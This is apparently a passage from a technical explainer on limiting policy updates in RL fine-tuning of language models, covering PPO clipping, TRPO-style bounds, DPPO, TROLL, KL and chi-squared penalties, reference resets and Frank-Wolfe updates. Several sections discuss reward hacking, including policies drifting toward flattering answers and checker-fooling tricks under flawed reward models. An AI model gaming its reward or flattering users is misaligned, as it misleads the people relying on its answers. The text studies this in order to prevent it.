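| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 (flat) |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 (flat) | −3.0 |

Once a good action has become at least 20% more likely, or a bad one at least 20% less likely, the value is flat in the ratio, so that sample contributes no gradient. If a good action has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the minimum keeps the unclipped value, and the gradient pushes the policy back.

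PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples. It then treats the updated policy as the old one, which resets every probability ratio to 1, and collects a new batch. In one robot task, the first update moved the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring an untrained policy 0 and the best run 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. The best fixed KL penalty averaged 0.72, and the best adaptive one 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot performed much worse than before training.

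PPO's clipping is not a true trust region. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) stress in *OR ELSE* that it doesn't bound the KL divergence, the size of an optimiser step or the total drift. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but other samples can still change the same action's probability because all samples update the same network.

### Why long answers weaken the guarantee

TRPO's bound is useless for a language model that receives one undiscounted reward at the end of its answer, because C becomes infinite at γ = 1. Qi and colleagues derive a version for answers of up to T tokens:

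J(new) − J(old) ≥ estimated gain − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' next-token distributions in any context. In the two-sentence example, treating each sentence as one token gives T = 2. With p = 20%, D is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.04, twice the actual error.

For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, D = 0.001 gives a penalty of 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.001², or almost 2. The estimated gain can't exceed 2ξTD, which is also 2, so the bound guarantees practically nothing. If D = 0.0001, the penalty falls to 0.02, while the estimated gain could be as large as 0.2. A useful guarantee for a long answer therefore requires extremely small changes at every token.

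Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that looks looser because its penalty is linear:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ estimated gain − 4ξS,

where S is the expected sum of the total variations along an answer that the old policy writes. If every token changes equally, S = TD, and this bound is tighter only when D exceeds 2/(T − 1), or about 0.002 for 1,000 tokens. It is much tighter when the change is concentrated. If one token's distribution shifts by 0.1 and the others stay the same, the linear penalty is 0.4 and the quadratic one is almost 20,000.

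The linear bound can limit the damage from an update, but it can never prove that the update helps, because the estimated gain is at most 2ξS by the definition of total variation, and the penalty is twice that.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tightens the quadratic bound. The classical proof lets the difference between old and new contexts grow in proportion to the number of tokens so far. Li and colleagues instead apply Pinsker's inequality to the accumulated KL divergence, so the difference grows only with the square root of that number. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, this reduces the maximum error from 1,677 to 35. If the divergence over the whole answer is also small, another bound gives 8.2, or 4.1 with direct measurements of total variation. Even 4.1 is four times the maximum reward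 in their setting.

All of these bounds except the linear one depend on the largest divergence in any context. A low average doesn't rule out a large maximum, because a context that almost never occurs can have a large divergence and barely affect the average. Li and colleagues point out that leaving a badly mismatched token out of the training loss doesn't make the two policies any more alike.

Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards an entire answer if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. The guarantee applies only if every context the policy could reach meets the threshold, in which case the method discards nothing. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using the share of answers kept as a warning signal, and recommend keeping it above 70%. In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, masking kept training stable while PPO clipping made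 it less stable. One successful run used a threshold of 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the calculation above, so the theory does not explain why it succeeded.

### Limiting the probability moved instead of the ratio

PPO's probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a language model's policy has changed, because the model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely.

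| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside PPO's 0.8–1.2 range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | no |

PPO clips the change to the rare token, which moves less than 1% of the probability, but can leave the change to the common token unclipped, even though it moves 19%. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's choices, and PPO in effect estimates that average from one sampled token. In a training run that Qi and colleagues examined, the tokens PPO clipped most often included ones that matter for reasoning, such as numbers, mathematical symbols and words like "Wait" and "Thus".

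Their replacement, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would push the sampled token's probability further from the rollout policy's and the two policies already differ by more than a threshold. The simplest version measures the difference by the change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO would allow the change to the rare token in the table and block any further fall in the common token's probability. This measure never exceeds the true total variation, but it can miss changes among the other tokens. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

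Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach a perfect score. DPPO did, while methods without a trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates. The collapse appeared to come from at most 0.5% of updates, which followed wrong answers and cut a token's probability by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only those updates stabilised training.

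The choice of old policy also mattered. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the programs give the same model different probabilities in each. When Qi and colleagues measured DPPO's divergence from the training program's probabilities, training collapsed, but it was stable when they used probabilities from the program that had generated the answers. This fits the performance difference identity, in which the old visits are those of the policy that supplied the samples.

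In five larger experiments with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clipping and reached higher final scores on competition mathematics. This is good evidence against ratio clipping, but it doesn't support the theoretical guarantee, because DPPO's thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 are more than a thousand times the 0.0001 that made the quadratic bound useful for 1,000 tokens.

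### Projection and smooth margins

Clipping and DPPO both discard the gradient from a sample that has moved too far. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) keeps it by projecting the new policy back into the trust region. If the KL divergence at a token exceeds a limit, TROLL finds the distribution within the limit that is closest to the new one. Its log-probabilities are a weighted average of the old and new ones, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the old probabilities of two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1, the new ones are 0.6 and 0.4, and the limit is 0.056 nats. The projection gives both policies equal weight, and the result is 0.79 and 0.21. An extra term in the loss pulls the model towards the projected distribution.

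Projecting a full vocabulary would take too much memory, so TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens. Five to ten tokens usually hold 99.999% of the probability.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO and TROLL solved 69% of held-out problems from its mathematics training set, compared with 64% when trained with GRPO and clipping. With PPO's method of estimating advantages, the figures were 72% and 60%. TROLL's benefit was less consistent on a broader set of mathematics tests, where it improved GRPO's score by only one percentage point. Becker and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on automatically checked mathematics and programming tasks, so the results don't show how TROLL behaves with a learned reward model.

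Rane and colleagues used a learned reward model. Their method, Output Reset, replaces PPO's clipped objective with a smooth one. For a token with a positive advantage, the target for log r is 0.2. The loss is the square of the shortfall and is zero once log r reaches the target. For a negative advantage, the target is −0.2. The gradient therefore shrinks gradually instead of stopping abruptly as it does in PPO.

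Over three runs of each method with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Output Reset raised PPO's average reward-model score from 0.20 to 0.50 but lowered GRPO's from 0.49 to 0.46. These scores are weak evidence of better answers, because the reward model agreed with human choices on only about 60% of pairs. The drift measurements are more informative, because with GRPO the average absolute value of log r was mostly between 5 and 13 under both objectives, and even a value of 5 means a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 150. Rane and colleagues could fit only two answers per prompt in memory, which may have made the drift worse, but their results show that neither clipping nor a smooth margin guarantees a small update.

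### How permitted steps add up

Even if every update stays within its limit, this does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole of training. TRPO, PPO, DPPO and TROLL all measure change from the rollout policy or a recent copy of it, and this starting point changes with each new batch. Becker and colleagues state that TROLL does not keep the policy near a fixed reference.

Moving the trust region is the right way to control the error in the surrogate, because each new batch provides up-to-date state visits and advantages. But this does not update the reward model, which is still based on its original data no matter how recent the rollout policy is.

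Suppose a policy chooses between a frank answer and a flattering one, and the reward model wrongly prefers flattery. The flattering answer starts with a probability of 1%. If each update can move the policy by up to 0.01 nats, as in TRPO's robot experiments, about 20 updates can raise that probability to 99%. The KL divergences of these updates add up to only 0.2 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the original, well past the 0.9 nats at which the true gain peaked in the earlier example of rare exploits. Reducing the limit to 0.001 nats per update would only increase the number of updates to about 60. Becker and colleagues similarly found that a stricter KL limit slowed training but did not change the final success rate.

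Each of those 20 updates raises the expected proxy reward, as the theory predicts. The guarantee of steady improvement applies to whatever reward the algorithm receives, so with a flawed reward model the updates can lead steadily to overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues used PPO in their reinforcement learning experiments, and the gold score still peaked and then fell.

DPPO produced the same pattern when Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, its reward was 51, compared with 37 for GRPO. It also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge open-ended answers. Its length-adjusted win rate was 81%, against 77% for GRPO and 59% for the initial model. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. To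 limit total drift, many RLHF systems penalise distance from a fixed reference policy.

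## What does a KL penalty do, and from which policy should it measure?

A KL penalty subtracts β × KL(π, ref) from the expected reward, where ref is the reference policy and β is a number the developers choose. Because the reference usually stays fixed during training, the penalty grows with the policy's total distance from it. Trust regions do not limit this total distance.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

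For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)).

The policy that maximises it is

π\*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero if π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximiser.

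If one answer scores a point more than another, its probability relative to the other is exp(1/β) times higher at the penalised optimum than in the reference policy, or 7.4 times for β = 0.5. Two answers with the same score keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference, whatever the value of β. Suppose an automatic checker gives the same score to correct solutions and to a trick that fools it. If 5% of the reference's accepted answers use the trick, 5% of the accepted answers at the penalised optimum will use it too.

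This can be a disadvantage. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made such tricks rarer than in the original model. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction.

### How β determines the distance

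Developers choose β, but how far the policy moves also depends on the scores. For normal scores with standard deviation s, the KL divergence calculated earlier becomes s²/(2β²). With β = 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 nats for s = 0.5 and 8 nats for s = 2. The policy therefore moves furthest on prompts where the scores vary most, whether or not those scores are accurate.

The earlier three-answer example, where F rewards quality and variety, shows the effect on the true objective. Fixing the uniform policy's reward of (0.667, 0.467, −0.133) and penalising KL from that policy gives the following optima.

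| β | Probabilities | KL (nats) | Estimated F | True F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.44, 0.36, 0.20) | 0.05 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | (0.53, 0.36, 0.11) | 0.16 | 0.675 | 0.630 |
| 0.28 | (0.65, 0.32, 0.04) | 0.33 | 0.740 | 0.647 |
| 0.1 | (0.88, 0.12, 0.00) | 0.73 | 0.809 | 0.581 |
| near 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.10 | 0.833 | 0.500 |

True F peaks at a β of about 0.28, but the estimated values keep rising, so the peak can't be detected from them. No β reaches the maximum of 0.66, because the path does not pass through the best policy, (0.6, 0.4, 0).

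One can instead set a hard limit on the KL divergence and maximise the reward within it. The solution has the same exponential form, with β set so that the policy uses the whole limit. A limit of 0.33 nats therefore gives the same policy as β = 0.28. If every score doubled, the hard limit would still give the same policy, but the policy with β = 0.28 would move to 0.59 nats and F would fall to 0.617. On the other hand, if the scores barely differ, a penalty leaves the policy almost unchanged, whereas a hard limit lets it use the full allowance for a negligible gain.

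Early stopping is a third option. In an idealised version of training, each update multiplies the probabilities by exp(step size × reward) and rescales them. When the step sizes add up to t, the policy equals the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/t, so stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. Similarly, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. A penalised run does settle at a definite distance, though, while early stopping requires a signal for when to stop.

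### What training programs actually penalise

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong gradient.

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is log(π/ref) for each sampled answer. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy. If developers instead add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. GRPO's usual estimate is u − 1 − log u, where u = ref/π. It varies less between samples, but adding it to the loss also gives a biased gradient.

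Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. With the simple estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the reward and unstable when it was in the loss. With GRPO's estimate, training was stable when the estimate was in the loss and collapsed when it was in the reward. The correct gradient also gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that half the squared log-ratio also gives a correct gradient when added to the loss, again with samples from the current policy.

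Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculate where GRPO's version leads. Ignoring clipping, training settles at

π(y) = ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the answer's advantage under the final policy. If there are only two possible answers and the sampled groups are large, the size of the reward gap cancels out, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), as long as the reference sometimes gives it.

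Suppose a flattering answer has a 1% probability and scores 0.01 points more than a frank one. With β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, an exact KL penalty would let the flattering answer's probability rise to 1.3%, while GRPO would let it rise to 99.8%. A value of β that restricts a policy under one training method can therefore barely restrict it under another.

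### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference can also hold back a policy that is still improving. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes this problem in a long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. Even with β at 0.0001, the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference, leaving little room for further updates. When validation scores stalled or fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy and restarted the optimiser.

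After the first of these reference resets, scores improved again with the same data and settings. This is limited evidence that changing the reference helped, because the restart also cleared the optimiser's state. At later resets, the researchers often changed the data, reward or sampling too.

If the reward stays the same, resets gradually cancel the penalty. The optimum of the first round is proportional to ref × exp(r/β). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, giving ref × exp(2r/β). After i rounds the policy is proportional to

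ref(y) exp(i r(y)/β) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/(β/i)),

which is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/i. As the number of rounds grows, the policy approaches one that gives only the highest-scoring answers.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, F is 0.587 after one round, 0.630 after two and 0.581 after ten, the same values as in the table's rows for β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. Resets may be acceptable if an automatic checker is nearly always right. With a flawed reward model, resets alone only delay overoptimisation.

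### Recomputing the reward at each reset

The outcome changes if developers recompute the slope of F whenever they reset the reference. Each round then multiplies the current probabilities by exp((q − p)/β), where q lists the answers' qualities and p is the policy at the start of the round. This is a form of mirror descent. The following values are for β = 1.

| Rounds | F with the original reward | F with a recomputed reward |
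|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.660 |

Training with the recomputed reward is slightly slower at first but produces the best policy. The reset is appropriate here because the penalty measures distance from the policy at which the reward is correct.

The value of β still matters within each round. The linear estimate of F is too high by half the squared distance between the old and new probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality implies that this error is at most the KL divergence. If β is at least 1, the penalty is at least as large as the error, so no round can lower F. With β = 0.1, the policy gives answer 1 with probability 0.88 after the first round and answer 2 with probability 0.97 after the second, and F falls to 0.33.

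Recomputing the reward also helps with a fixed reference. The target is then the policy that maximises F minus β times the KL divergence from the uniform policy. For β = 0.1, this policy has F = 0.651, compared with 0.581 when the reward is out of date. For β = 1, F is only 0.57, because the penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

### Experiments with a learned reward model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested resetting the reference policy without changing the reward model. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs for the proxy and to compare the final summaries with reference summaries. The researchers reset the reference policy every 200 gradient steps and tuned β separately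 for training with and without resets.

| Model | Win rate before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β worked as well as resets. Keeping the original reference but lowering the penalty to β/i in round i worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

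These results seem to conflict with the β/i identity. Ackermann and colleagues tested it by comparing resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Identical policies would have had identical gold rewards, so at least one run had not reached the shared optimum.

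Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy reward. They argue that sharp peaks in the proxy reward are often errors, so the reward model should be more accurate in flat regions. After each reset, the size of the gradient rose, then fell once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, so did the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers. Longer rounds also gave more gold reward at a given KL divergence, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

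The measurements support the explanation but don't establish that flatness made the reward model more accurate. The accompanying proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and neither assumption holds for text. The identity might also fail for a simpler reason. Ackermann and colleagues put GRPO's KL estimate in the loss, so each round has the optimum that Vojnovic and Yun calculated. The factors 1/(1 − A/β) from several rounds don't generally combine to match a single run with β/i. Repeating the experiment with a correct KL gradient would help separate the explanations.

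The advantage also largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of more varied instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. Resets achieved a win rate of 17.4%, compared with 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty, on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.1% compared with 27.6% on one with 1.5 billion, and 49.2% compared with 52.8% on one with 3 billion. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and resets beat the ordinary penalty only with the most accurate reward model. Resets may therefore help when the reward model is good, but they don't reliably protect a policy from a poor one.

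### Chi-squared penalties

Another way to strengthen the protection is to change the measure of distance while keeping the reference fixed. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses KL as one member of a large family of penalties. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and recommend chi-squared divergence.

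With a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy satisfies

π(y)/ref(y) = 1 + (r(y) − c)/β,

or zero if the right side is negative. The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to R, it can't exceed 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty.

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to an answer that the reference produces once in 1,000 samples, and gives every other answer 0. At the optimum, the policy produces the overrated answer 96% of the time with the KL penalty and 1.1% of the time with the chi-squared penalty.

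The chi-squared penalty also limits the harm from error in the estimated gain, which the earlier bound puts at no more than SD(e) × √χ². Subtracting the penalty from this bound leaves SD(e)√χ² − (β/2)χ², which is never more than SD(e)²/(2β), however far the policy moves. The penalised optimum can therefore be worse than the reference by at most that amount. If the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference and β = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.05. A larger β reduces the possible loss but also limits the possible improvement.

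Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.05% of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The rest of the time, it gives a common answer worth 0. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither rare answer, in which case the reward model may confuse the two. The table shows the results if it does.

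| β | Probability of the bad rare answer, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of the bad rare answer, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.42 | 0.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.145 | 3.0% | 0.47 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.072 | 51% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.50 |

With the best β, the KL penalty loses only about 0.03 of the 0.5 available from the safe answer. Halving that β is disastrous under KL but makes almost no difference under chi-squared.

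### Preference optimisation with chi-squared

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms described earlier. DPO solves the exponential formula for the reward, which gives β log(π(y)/ref(y)) plus a constant. It then uses this expression as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels.

The χPO method replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π(y)/ref(y), which amounts to penalising both KL and half the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm is necessary because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, an answer's probability can fall to exactly zero, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy.

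Given n comparisons, χPO's shortfall relative to any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent the ideal penalised policy. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and developers don't know that coverage.

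Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting for DPO, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates longer training and a badly chosen β, as Laidlaw and colleagues also found for chi-squared penalties in other tasks. Part of this advantage arises because χPO adds a second penalty at the same β. χPO doesn't prevent overoptimisation entirely, since its win rate fell to 48.0% after four passes at β = 0.05.

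### Measuring from two policies at once

A KL penalty measured from the original policy suits a reward model trained on that policy's answers, but when developers recompute the reward each round, the current policy is a suitable reference. The two penalties can be combined, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies penalties with more than one reference. A weighted sum of KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty measured from the weighted geometric mean of the references, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

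The penalty can be split, with a share w measured from the original policy and the rest from the policy at the start of each round. If the reward never changes, repeated rounds converge to the optimum of a single run with a penalty of wβ measured only from the original policy. Even a small w therefore limits how far the policy can move over repeated rounds. With β = 1 and w = 0.28, the three-answer example settles at F = 0.647 instead of falling to 0.5.

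Huang and colleagues use a similar combination for preferences that no single score can represent, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They first train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. In each round, an answer's reward depends on how often the model predicts it would beat answers from the current policy. The combined chi-squared and KL penalty measures distance from the original policy, to guard against errors in the preference model. A second penalty, measured from the current policy, limits each update because the reward will change in the next round.

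The new rewards in this method come from the same preference model and require no further human judgements, so the theoretical guarantee still depends on the original data. That data must cover strong alternatives to whatever policy the algorithm produces. Huang and colleagues prove that covering only the best policy is not enough.

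## How do Frank-Wolfe updates limit a policy's movement?

Trust regions and KL penalties discourage an algorithm from choosing distant policies. A Frank-Wolfe update instead searches among all policies, then mixes only a small share of the one it finds into the current policy. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956 as a general optimisation technique. In reinforcement learning, it suits goals such as variety or imitation, where the reward changes with the policy.

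### The second step of the three-answer example

For a utility F and a policy with occupancy measure μ, each update has three steps.

1. Calculate the slope of F at μ and use it as the reward.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward, and call its occupancy measure ν.
3. Replace μ with (1 − α)μ + αν, where the share α is between 0 and 1.

The algorithm then recalculates the reward and repeats the process. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the first update moved a uniform policy halfway towards answer 1, which raised F from 0.5 to 0.583. The reward is now (0.333, 0.633, 0.033), so the best policy for it always gives answer 2. Mixing in a share α of that policy changes F by

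0.3α − 0.583α².

The first term is the estimated gain and the second is the error caused by the goal's curvature. The best share is 0.3 / (2 × 0.583) = 0.257, which raises F to 0.622. Adopting the new policy completely would lower F to 0.3.

The next table shows further updates, each made with the best share. The gap is the largest gain any policy could achieve under the current linear estimate.

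| Update | Answer favoured | Share α | Probabilities afterwards | F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | 0.583 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.257 | (0.50, 0.38, 0.12) | 0.622 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.206 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.631 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.113 | (0.53, 0.38, 0.09) | 0.636 | 0.050 |

Progress towards the maximum of 0.66 slows because the updates alternate between answers 1 and 2. Answer 3 should have zero probability, but each update reduces its probability by only a fraction α.

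An "away step" fixes this by removing weight from a bad component of the mixture. If the third update were an away step from answer 3, it would remove that answer completely and raise F to 0.659. One more update would then reach the optimum.

### How quickly the updates converge

*Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* (Jaggi, 2013) measures a goal's curvature with a constant C, the smallest number for which the linear estimate is off by at most Cα²/2 when the policy moves a fraction α of the way to any other policy. C is 0 for a linear goal and 2 for the three-answer example.

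Let h be the improvement still available. For a concave goal, the gap is at least h, so one update leaves at most

(1 − α)h + Cα²/2.

With shares of α = 2/(k + 2), where k counts the updates already made, this inequality implies that the remaining improvement after k updates is at most 2C/(k + 2). In the three-answer example, this bound guarantees a policy within 0.01 of the best after 398 updates. Actual progress is much faster. F is 0.5, 0.589, 0.656, 0.62 and 0.66 after each of the first five updates.

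The first of these shares is 1, so the first update discards the starting policy entirely. The standard schedule can therefore find the optimum, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the starting policy. A constant share discards the old policy more gradually, but the bound then never falls below Cα/2.

The 1/k rate is the best possible for some goals if each update adds only one policy to the mixture. Suppose a prompt has thousands of equally good answers and the designers want to avoid repeats. If each policy always gives one answer, two answers drawn from a mixture of k policies will match at least 1/k of the time, whichever policies the algorithm chooses.

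The gap provides a stopping rule. If the gap is 0.05, no policy can improve F by more than 0.05. The best possible F is usually unknown, but the algorithm calculates the gap anyway when it finds the best policy for the current reward. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023) explains that the gap is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. The gap can rise from one update to the next, as it does after the third update in the table, so Jaggi's guarantee applies to the smallest gap so far, which is at most 6.75C/(K + 2) after K updates.

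These guarantees assume that the reward is the slope of the true objective. If the slope comes from a reward model instead, the gap measures how much higher the policy could score on that model, and a small gap is not evidence that the true objective is near its maximum.

### Mixing policies is different from averaging them

For one-shot answers, mixing occupancy measures means averaging the probabilities of whole answers. In tasks with several steps, it is not the same as averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step. In the earlier task of opening a door and then picking up a coin, suppose that one policy always does both and another never does either. If the agent picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, it gets the coin half the time. If it averages their probabilities at every step, it opens the door half the time and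 picks up the coin in half of those episodes, so it succeeds in only a quarter of all episodes.

Choosing one policy at random at the start of each episode mixes the policies' occupancy measures exactly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proves that the entropy of the states an agent visits is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities. Averaging action probabilities can therefore hurt exploration by lowering this entropy, even when mixing occupancy measures would not.

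A single policy can reproduce the mixture if it weights each component by how often that component reaches the current state. Its probability of taking action a in state s is

μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′),

where μ is the mixed occupancy measure and the sum runs over all actions a′. This policy opens the door half the time but always picks up the coin afterwards, because only the successful policy ever gets through the door. For a language model, the equivalent calculation would weight each stored model's next-token probabilities by how likely that model was to write the text so far. This would require running every stored model at every token, so it is cheaper to choose one model for each prompt.

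Averaging the weights of two neural networks differs from mixing their output probabilities, and the Frank-Wolfe guarantees do not cover it. Suppose the old model gives a flattering answer 0.1% of the time and the new one gives it 99.9% of the time. Mixing in 5% of the new model's probabilities raises the chance of that answer to 5.1%. If the log-odds depended linearly on the weights, averaging the weights in the same proportions would raise it to only 0.2%. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the result could be far from either figure.

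### Exploration and imitation

Hazan and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe updates to train agents that visit as many different states as possible. In each round, their algorithm estimates how often the current mixture visits each state, calculates the slope of the goal, trains a policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture. With a constant share η, the final shortfall after T rounds is at most

B exp(−ηT) + ηβ + 2βε₀ + ε₁.

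B and β describe how steep and how curved the goal is, ε₀ is the error in the estimated state frequencies, and ε₁ is how far each newly trained policy falls short on its reward. More rounds shrink only the first term. A smaller share reduces the second, but the other two remain unless the estimates and the training improve.

If a goal is already smooth, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, so Hazan and colleagues optimise a smoothed version of it, and the number of rounds their theorem requires grows with the number of states.

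They tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging a pendulum, and moving a four-legged robot called Ant. The mixture's entropy rose from round to round in all three. As the mixture grew, Ant reached more distinct locations in the same amount of time. The researchers described the experiments as a proof of concept and compared the method only with an agent that acted at random. For Ant, they also measured entropy on a coarse seven-dimensional summary of its 29-dimensional state.

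Frank-Wolfe updates were used earlier for imitation. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method for learning from an expert whose reward is unknown but depends linearly on known features, such as a car's speed and its collisions. The method uses the difference between the expert's average features and the learner's as the reward, finds the best policy for that reward and mixes it into the learner's policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that these are Frank-Wolfe updates for minimising the squared distance between the two sets of average features.

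The method is practical because finding the best policy for a given reward is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which can be solved without listing every policy. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about a million billion, which is too many to list.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues also prove that with away steps the error shrinks exponentially, as exp(−ρt) after t updates, whereas the standard method guarantees only a 1/t rate. The constant ρ depends on the shape of the set of possible feature averages and may be very small. In ten runs on a 25-cell grid and ten on a simulated three-lane motorway, away steps brought the learner closer to the expert than the standard updates did.

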